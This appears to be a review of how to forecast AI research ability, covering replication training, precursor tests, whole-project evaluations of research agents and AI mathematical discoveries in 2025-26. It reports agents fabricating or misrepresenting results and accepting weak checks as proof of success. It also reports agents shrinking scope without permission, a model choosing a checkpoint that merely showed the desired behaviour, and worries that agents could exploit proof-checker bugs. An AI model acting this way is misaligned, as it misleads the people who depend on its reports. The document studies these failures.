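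Some of that learning looks like research judgement. In one task, Faraday had to show that a network could learn to produce a precisely timed signal. When the first training attempts failed, the coding agent tried to set the network's connections by hand. Faraday stopped it, because the figure was supposed to show what the network had learned, and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then selected a saved version that happened to show it.

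To test more than replication, Falck and colleagues had Claude invent 20 variations on existing tasks. Half kept the original claim but used different data, and half tested a different claim in the same setting. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. But the comparison didn't include the agent before training, so we can't tell how much of Faraday's advantage came from practising replication. Half of the variations also came from papers in Faraday's training set, and every task still supplied the claim to test.

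The scores are also uncertain. Nobody had checked the judge model against human opinion on the invented tasks. On ordinary replications, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts. Those cases were chosen because the same model had ranked the attempts differently when given simpler instructions. The experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.30 with one another. Falck and colleagues also gave experts 41 attempts on which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, and the experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. There is good evidence that training on replication improves replication in new fields, but only a hint that it improves other research skills.

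Lu and colleagues trained a different skill in isolation, that of proposing research ideas. They trained Qwen3-8B, an even smaller model, on records and results from Scientist World. GPT-5.6 Sol then carried out its ideas on ten papers that Qwen3-8B hadn't seen. The median score of the ideas rose from 41 to 106, on a scale where zero matches the paper's method and 100 is the average size of the frontier models' gains or losses. Qwen3-8B still couldn't implement and debug such projects itself.

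A model can therefore propose ideas at about the frontier level, at least on problems with a clear metric, before it can carry out a project. Most warning schemes assume the reverse order. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the execution skills, so the result doesn't show that a system can do research without them. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together, because the small model would fail a test of long research tasks and a test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not include the small model's ideas.

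### A precursor inside the network

Researchers can also look for a precursor inside a single model as it trains. Howe trained small networks and also examined saved versions, or checkpoints, of public models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. In all seven series of checkpoints, an internal component that looks back one word-piece appeared before the model could copy a repeated sequence.

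In the Pythia models, the component was clearly present after about 1.1 billion tokens of training, when the models could hardly copy. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, they copied well. In OLMo 2, the component was present at one billion tokens and copying had appeared by 21 billion, but those checkpoints are too far apart to give a useful estimate of the lead time. All five Pythia series began copying at the same checkpoint, so they can confirm that the component comes first but can't show whether models that develop it earlier also copy earlier.

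Howe's own networks gave more precise timings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step, the number of steps between the precursor and the ability more than doubled, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have been wrong. The precursor's relative position was much steadier. Across 80 training runs, it usually appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, and a rule based on this proportion correctly predicted the timing in five new runs.

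Copying a sequence is very different from making a discovery. Researchers know how copying works and can measure it directly at any checkpoint, but nobody has identified a comparable mechanism for choosing a worthwhile question. A project also depends on tools and on many decisions made over hours or days. A frontier developer normally trains each model once and has no matching version that can't do science, so it couldn't count false alarms as Howe did.

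### What one general factor leaves unexplained

Scores on skills and projects might be linked only because stronger models do better at everything. Factor analysis is a way to check this. It takes a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden factors that could reproduce the scores. If one factor reproduces most of the table, the tests are largely measuring the same differences between models.

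ASI-Bench provides a small example. Across twelve of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold, including the strongest, scores with full instructions and scores with no method given have a correlation of about 0.93. When two tests with a positive correlation *r* are put on the same scale, a single factor accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of their total variation. Here that is about 97%, which seems to leave almost no variation for specific skills to explain.

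The percentage is misleadingly high, partly because two unrelated tests would give 50%. The remaining 3% can also contain differences that matter. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting scored 72.3 and 71.8 with full instructions, but 40.7 and 51.6 without the method. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have expected the two systems to do equally well on their own. Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5 only once, but scores without the method usually varied by less than four points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

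The correlation is also high because the twelve systems range from weak to strong. Among the four that scored above 60 with full instructions, it falls to about 0.66. Four systems are far too few for a reliable estimate, but correlations normally fall when the systems are closer in ability. A lower correlation is a problem for warning tests, which have to distinguish between the strongest systems.

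Progress over time can also create a general factor. If new models are better than old ones at both translation and replication, the two scores will rise together even if neither skill contributes to the other. A strong general factor therefore can't show that replication is a necessary step towards discovery. When the general factor is strong, a specific precursor should predict the target better than a general score does.

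Researchers could predict project results from general ability, then check whether adding the specific skill makes the predictions more accurate. In ASI-Bench, scores with full instructions typically predict scores without the method to within about four points. Scores with only the method given are a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96. This improvement is too small to trust with twelve systems, though it would make sense if rebuilding a procedure from a short description were closer to independent research than following full instructions.

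Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it works from the differences between models. Song and colleagues found that leading models from four companies tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. On four of 22 questions about making a type of porous crystal, they all gave the same wrong answer. If every current model is equally unable to make open-ended discoveries, their scores for that ability don't vary, and researchers can't estimate how closely it correlates with the general factor until some models have it and others don't.

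## Complete research projects judged by experts or against expert solutions

Testing agents on whole research projects can reveal a weakness that every current model shares. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Agents failed in all 135 attempts to write a follow-up paper that met scientists' conditions, but the two best agents beat expert solutions on more than 80% of another set of research problems. Most of the difference comes from what the agents received at the start.

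### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper without seeing the paper. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The researchers who wrote the paper have spent months on the question, and they grade the agent's result.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether researchers can separately measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off, without access to the correct answers, when such a model becomes less accurate on new data. The agent also had to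 explain why the alarm worked better on this type of model than on others.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for graphics processors and full web access. It could start helper agents, have one review its draft, and send the draft to three outside AI reviewing tools. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose budgets they thought were sufficient. People intervened three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable papers.

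The agents completed all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But on a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both clear rejections.

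The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example". He credited the paper with one respectable result, an alarm based only on the model's predictions that beat two existing methods on synthetic data. On real data, the alarm's chance of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one fell from 76% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The personality paper's grader was also interested in one of its minor findings, that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

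### Five ways the projects failed

Both agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable result needs. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis and dropped it after small tests, often on data they had invented or picked by hand. A test too small to detect an effect can't show that the effect is absent, so the agents discarded their best ideas without properly examining them and ended up with their weakest.

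They also responded uncreatively to bad news, adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning experiments. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but its serious objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool when it recommended accepting early drafts.

Abandoning a failing approach doesn't require a new idea, but neither agent did so at the level of the whole project. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent the rest of the six days on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. It could have given the problem to a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used helpers this way. The task may have encouraged the agent to continue with the project, because it required a paper and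 gave the agent no way to report failure.

The fourth failure was poor use of time and money. Both agents spent less than half their budget for model use. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection without review.

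These five failures may share a cause. An agent that mistakes a tiny test for a decisive one, for example, has no reason to spend more money, explore for longer or return to an abandoned idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause, which some describe as a lack of creativity and others as poor judgement or becoming locked into an early conclusion. The cause matters for choosing a precursor test, because a test of how well agents weigh evidence would predict several of the failures only if they all result from weighing evidence poorly.

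### What two cases can establish

The repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol makes it unlikely that one model or scaffold caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and submitted a badly formatted draft. It misused its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money was gone by the time it began testing a promising solution on a larger scale. It did improve on the first attempt by finding a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings.

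The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have marked down a different approach. This bias probably can't explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, especially as the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. But it could easily change the verdict on a borderline paper, so the method will need blind graders as agents improve. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several project leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs.

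No human researchers worked under the same six-day limit, so the results show that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not how they compare with people working for a week. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, though each agent had to answer only one question from their paper. The models have also improved since then. Opus 4.8 did noticeably better with reasoning on than in earlier trials without it, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

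### Follow-up papers for working scientists

*Into the Unknown*, the test by Lee and colleagues, covers more cases and newer models, and gives agents more help. For each research direction, the agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's conditions for success. Agents had no time limit and could resume up to five times if they stopped early. In some directions the goal was to beat an existing method's score, but about half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma stops predicting simulation results.

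GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, checking whether the work was honest, complete, and successful by the scientist's standard. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers, reports that GPT-6 Astra had to justify its verdict on every item and cite evidence. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity check (11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5), only one was complete, and none met every condition for scientific success.

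The all-or-nothing rule makes the agents look more alike than they were. If a paper could miss up to a tenth of the conditions for success, GPT-6 Astra would pass on four of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each. Many failures were partly clerical, as 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a time-stamped plan written before the experiments. But 83 papers missed the scientific targets, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations. GPT-6 Astra's lead is a little doubtful because the same model was the judge.

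The integrity results seem to contradict the shadow evaluations. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the final papers that the same model wrote for them. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misrepresented results. Lee and colleagues' check was also broader. It covered any mismatch between a paper and its code (found in 90 papers), so a failure could mean anything from careless documentation to claiming an experiment that never took place.

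Working longer didn't seem to help. GPT-5.6 Sol met far more of the conditions than DeepSeek's model, though it typically worked for 2.9 hours and DeepSeek's model for 19.5. Individual agents also didn't tend to do better on the papers they worked on longest. These comparisons can't show what would happen if an agent had to keep working on the same paper, but they are consistent with the shadow evaluations, where agents stopped with most of their budget unused.

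### Beating experts when the target is clear

The Research Entrance Exam (Xuan, 2026, *REE*) produced almost the opposite result. It has 100 problems from active research in 23 fields, and experts in the relevant field reviewed each problem. An agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The exam then compares the agent's final solution with an established expert solution under similar conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both agents surpassed the expert solution within two hours.

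Opus 5.5 beat experts on 86 of 100 problems in the Research Entrance Exam but wrote no acceptable follow-up paper in 15 attempts in the shadow evaluations. The same model took both tests, so newer models can't explain the difference. In the exam, somebody had already chosen the problem, built a working solution and decided what would count as an improvement, so an agent could make a change, test it, keep it if it helped and try again. In a shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide what to build and what evidence would answer the question, and it had no score to show that its data were unsuitable.

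*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) tests AI agents on 12 problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Each has a lower reference score from a method that uses no knowledge of the field and an upper one from a reproduced published method. On seven of the 12, at least one model beat the published method. Deciding what makes one solution better than another is, according to the paper, the hard part of building such a test, and the people who wrote the problems had done this before the agents started.

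The comparison also depends on how strong the expert solution is. Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods. An established method may not have been tuned to the exact problem in the exam, so an agent that spent hours tuning its own would have an advantage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that agents matched the published results on only a minority of tasks in NatureBench, a set drawn from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Agents that beat experts on 86% of one set of problems therefore won't necessarily do as well across science, even on problems that can be scored.

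The FrontierML test falls between these extremes, because a scoring method exists but the agents can't see it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes the test, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026. Agents get 12 hours and powerful graphics processors to work on each of 25 machine-learning problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting its weights. They must invent their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

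| Test | Starting material | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Entrance Exam | Problem and working solution | A score to improve | Best agent beat experts on 86% of problems |
| FrontierML | Problem, papers and datasets | Hidden score, so agents build their own | No model reached the high level |
| Into the Unknown | Direction, original paper, code and data | Written conditions | No paper met them all |
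| Shadow evaluations | Question and background | Experts' judgement | Both papers rejected |

Across the four tests, agents do worse when they have to supply more of the measure of success themselves, but the tests also differ in difficulty and in how strictly they define a pass. For example, FrontierML's high level might be beyond most human researchers. Owen and Bye also found that a clear metric isn't always enough when progress needs a new idea. Researchers could isolate the effect of having to supply the measure by giving agents the same Research Entrance Exam problems with and without the starting solution and the score.

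### Papers from automated research systems

In other projects, agents write complete papers with less guidance from a particular scientist. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science, using a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. The agents' papers fell well short of the standard for leading conferences. Their main weakness was experimental rigour. The agents routinely failed to plan experiments properly, carry them out and report them faithfully, and they fabricated some results. A reviewer that saw only the manuscript tended to favour papers whose claims were framed honestly but narrowly. Agents in the shadow evaluations had responded to criticism by framing their claims in the same way.

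*MLReplicate* (2026) compared six paper-writing systems on tasks built from eight award-winning machine-learning papers. AI reviewers and then human experts assessed the 45 manuscripts and found frequent invented content and inconsistent methods. Systems that used more computing did not reliably write better papers. Both studies date from May 2026, so they can't show how current models would do. However, the later tests found some of the same faults.

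When an agent also chooses the question, the task description strongly influences its choice. In the first of Fujimura's 13 development runs, the instructions named no research area. The agent listed two candidate questions, picked a classic probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. Two later runs in computer science shared seven closely matching questions, although neither agent could see the other's work. After Fujimura removed the field from the instructions and suggested looking for societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems.

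Fujimura's final system used a detailed procedure to choose a question. The agent had to list recent technologies, look for fields where each could remove an obstacle, write at least 12 questions, and discard any that public data couldn't answer. A second model criticised the top five. A third later reran the finished study from its records. Its reviews found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the agent fixed them. The agent made better use of criticism than Kirgis and colleagues saw, perhaps because an agent can correct an interpretation without redesigning the study.

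One of the five final runs was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results. People gave the agents no research advice during the runs, but the agents worked from about 7,300 words of general instructions and another 2,400 on choosing a question. Those instructions contain a lot of human research judgement, including lists of mistakes to avoid, so the runs show that an agent can follow a sensible procedure for choosing questions but not that it could have devised one.

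### Acceptance by peer review

The best-known claim that AI could do complete research came from the company Sakana AI, which in 2025 entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in the blind review of a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Later that year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

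These results mattered at the time because they showed that an AI-generated paper could pass as competent research. But they are weak evidence of how often a system does good research, partly because developers can choose what to submit. The AI Scientist-v2 team picked its most promising outputs. If each of a system's papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives about a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, assuming independent decisions. A developer who reports an acceptance but not the other 19 submissions makes the system look much better than it is.

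Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers don't have to verify every detail, and many lack expertise in the exact topic. Blind review does have one clear advantage over shadow evaluations, because its reviewers can't penalise a paper for being written by an AI.

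The most serious problem for AI papers is that reviewers usually judge the manuscript without rerunning the work. Fujimura cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that logs and code reveal faults such as leaked test data and selective reporting far better than the finished paper does. Two thirds of the papers in Into the Unknown didn't match their own code, which someone reading only the paper would often miss. AI reviewers rated Fujimura's papers as workshop-level, but this is weak evidence because they read only the papers.

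### Skills present and missing when projects failed

Agents whose projects failed could usually find relevant literature, propose a reasonable first hypothesis, write and debug code, run many experiments and produce a document that looked like a paper. This supports the view that execution develops before research judgement. It also suggests that the ability to propose hypotheses develops before the ability to test them properly, even though proposing them is the more creative part of research.

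The agents were much worse at checking whether they had done what they set out to do. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had accepted weak or incomplete checks as proof of success. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from the same incomplete schedule, so the check showed that all 41 runs had finished. This is a failure of judgement in work that otherwise looks like ordinary engineering, so testing whether an agent's code runs would not detect it.

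In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or accepted a poor solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. The TabPFN and personality projects had different tasks and graders but failed in much the same way, so these weaknesses are less likely to have come from the choice of two papers.

These missing skills could limit the pace of research even if agents become extremely fast at everything else. AI as Normal Technology makes this point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If judgement takes half of a project's time, doing the other half a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall speed. But a company could still speed up its research a great deal by leaving the judgement to people,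 so failure at whole projects doesn't rule out a large effect on AI development.

The weaknesses are also less common in newer models. Into the Unknown reports that Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the integrity items and 60% of those specific to the research direction, while Opus 5.5 passed 90% and 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 89% and 75%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 98% and 84%. None of the four models produced a fully acceptable paper.

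## The record of AI discoveries

No model has completed an open-ended project that experts fully accept, but AI systems have been making discoveries on problems set for them since 2023. If contest mathematics, research-level tests or long software tasks are precursors of those discoveries, models should have succeeded at them first, and early enough to give useful warning.

### Discoveries by scored search

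FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, uses a language model to write many short programs and a separate program to score their output. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) applies it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The researchers chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and left the model only the central function to fill in.

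In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites whole programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Each of these problems had a numerical score that a program could compute.

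### From contest problems to unsolved ones

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. Contest problems are new to the models, but the setters know that a fairly short solution exists.

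AI's move to unsolved problems began with a mistaken claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in October 2025, after OpenAI staff announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found solutions to several Erdős problems in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Finding such papers is a useful research skill, but the results weren't new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 solved an Erdős problem that was still open, problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. A second system, Aristotle, wrote the proof in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done the work more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt.

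First Proof, a test from February 2026, came closer to ordinary mathematical research. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, reports that eleven mathematicians supplied ten unpublished problems from their own work. OpenAI submitted ten attempts and believes that at least five are probably correct. It lost confidence in a sixth after experts commented. Its staff interacted with the models manually during the attempts, so the score of about 50% reflects some human help.

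In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős with a counterexample (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows barely faster than *n*, meaning no faster than *n*^(1+ε) for any positive ε. The best upper bound, from 1984, was *n*^(4/3), and many papers had brought little improvement, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself and not only as a sign of things to come, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

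### Results from August to November 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared around the start of August and covers problems in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. Finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in model output at the company's commercial rates.

In the same month Claude improved a result about the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If true, the hypothesis would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the line. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a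 day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement.

The next, much larger result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released an AI-assisted proof of the stronger result that the motion can break down without any outside force.

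On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they include proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space a needle needs to point in many different directions. Retraction Watch counts solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them and must have completely solved a smaller share.

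Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also released on 20 November, was one of three major results within a week. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. These proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, which looks much like its determinant, with polynomially many additions and multiplications. A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*^2.25. Maier (2026) explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of human work had reached about *n*^2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be *n*^2. In October, OpenAI had published a method that achieves *n*^2.25, and the November proof showed that no method can do better.

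The table shows how each discovery came about. The last column lists tests that at least one frontier model had passed by the date of the discovery, and its entries are cumulative.

| Discovery | Who chose the problem | How people checked it | What people contributed | Tests already passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, December 2023 | Researchers | Scoring program | Scorer and program outline | None of the research tests |
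| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Researchers | Scoring program | A scorer for each problem | Two-hour research engineering |
| Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | Erdős | Lean | Feedback on a first attempt | Olympiad gold, reproduction |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | OpenAI, from Erdős's problems | Expert reading | Choice of problems | Half of First Proof, day-long software tasks |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI, from the Millennium list | Lean | Steering between groups of agents | No major addition |
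| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | OpenAI | Lean for about 45% | Mostly a single prompt | No major addition |
| Riemann, November 2026 | Alpöge | Lean, several checkers | Six weeks of expert guidance | No major addition |
| VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | A famous open problem | Lean | Choice of problem | No major addition |
| Matrix exponent, November 2026 | A famous open problem | Lean for the exponent, outside proofs of the faster method | Choice of problem | No major addition |

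### Human judgement in the largest results

People chose the problem in every row of the table. In the largest results, they also made decisions during the work that an AI doing open-ended research would have to make alone.

In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, agents supplied the mathematics, but people decided where to direct the effort and when to change course. The project began with a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, which was useful because researchers put more effort into a problem they believe has just been solved. The company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, including a related question about fluids without friction, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then judged that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the solution to the frictionless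 question. They also collected the best insights from each group of agents and passed them to other groups.

The agents also built on a human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built breakdowns out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. The combined solution needed an outside force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, and the AI-assisted work removed that obstacle. OpenAI and the rival team of Buckmaster and Alpöge disagreed about what each owed to the other's work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's method for the full problem was similar to the one the pair had been using.

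The Riemann proof depended on expert guidance for longer. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a note in which Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of adapting a method for curves over finite fields to the ordinary integers. Without Alpöge's guidance, the attempt might have taken longer or failed.

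The October manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, although each result is less famous and someone still had to compile a list of 4,000 questions worth asking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points to the same contrast between months of expert-guided work and results that mostly came from one prompt.

### What a formal check settles

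Lean removes most doubt about whether a proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirms that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof contains no invalid step. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one. These extra checks matter more as models improve. Breitner, who wrote one of those two checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to try.

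A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. The theorem is still proved, but someone learning the method from the written version may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked. Manuscripts without a formal proof are less reliable. About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code. People had to find any mistakes in the remaining papers, roughly 400 of them, and OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error.

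The record also omits most failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The October figures are a rare exception, and they are in line with GPT-6 Astra's 3% to 7% on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark. A different choice of problems could easily raise or lower such rates.

### The lead time depends on the target

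The next table gives the number of months from each of three tests to each discovery. A negative number means the discovery came first, so the test gave no warning of it.

| Target | From Olympiad gold (July 2025) | From First Proof (February 2026) | From solving CORE-Bench (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap set, December 2023 | −19 | −26 | −24 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | −2 | −9 | −7 |
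| Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Riemann, VP ≠ VNP and the matrix exponent, November 2026 | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| Open-ended discovery | Over 16 so far | Over 9 so far | Over 11 so far |

As a warning of AI discovery, Olympiad gold came 19 months late, 10 months early or 16 months early, depending on which discovery is counted. If a warning counts as correct only when the discovery follows within twelve months, the gold medal was a correct warning for the unit distance result and a false alarm for Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Using silver as the threshold instead would add a year to every figure in that column, because a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024.

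The lead times in the last column of the table are easy to overinterpret. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can rerun published code, appears to give nine months' notice of Navier–Stokes, more than First Proof does, yet rerunning code has almost nothing to do with fluid equations or prime numbers. When all abilities are improving quickly, any test that models pass in 2025 will precede any discovery they make in 2026, whether or not the two are related.

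First Proof resembles the target ability more closely than the Olympiad does, and it gave less warning. This tradeoff is common with realistic tests. A test that closely matches the target ability is more likely to be a reliable sign of it, but models will pass the test only when they nearly have that ability.

These dates also overstate the warning time for some individual models. OpenAI had been training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof since 28 August, and the agents finished on 5 September. Even a perfect test on the first day of training would have given only eight days' warning. The proof came months before any public release of that model, so testing it only just before release would have been too late.

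The reliability and cost of discoveries matter too. By May 2026, AI had met the target of one important result from any number of attempts, but the October model fell just short of solving a tenth of the open problems that people pose. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes result at several million dollars, compared with roughly $2,000 for the ten results in August. A developer could produce an important result years before small groups can afford to.

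### Slow experiments and missing skills

In the experimental sciences, AI systems were producing ideas that laboratory experiments supported before models won Olympiad gold. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses about a goal that scientists set. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in laboratory dishes. It also proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses. A team in London had already confirmed this but hadn't yet published it. The team's earlier papers contained part of the idea, which made the final step easier.

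In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) went further by letting agents analyse the results and choose follow-up experiments. Their system suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for a common cause of blindness in old age. People ran the experiments, and the drug had the intended effect on cells, but whether it helps patients is unknown.

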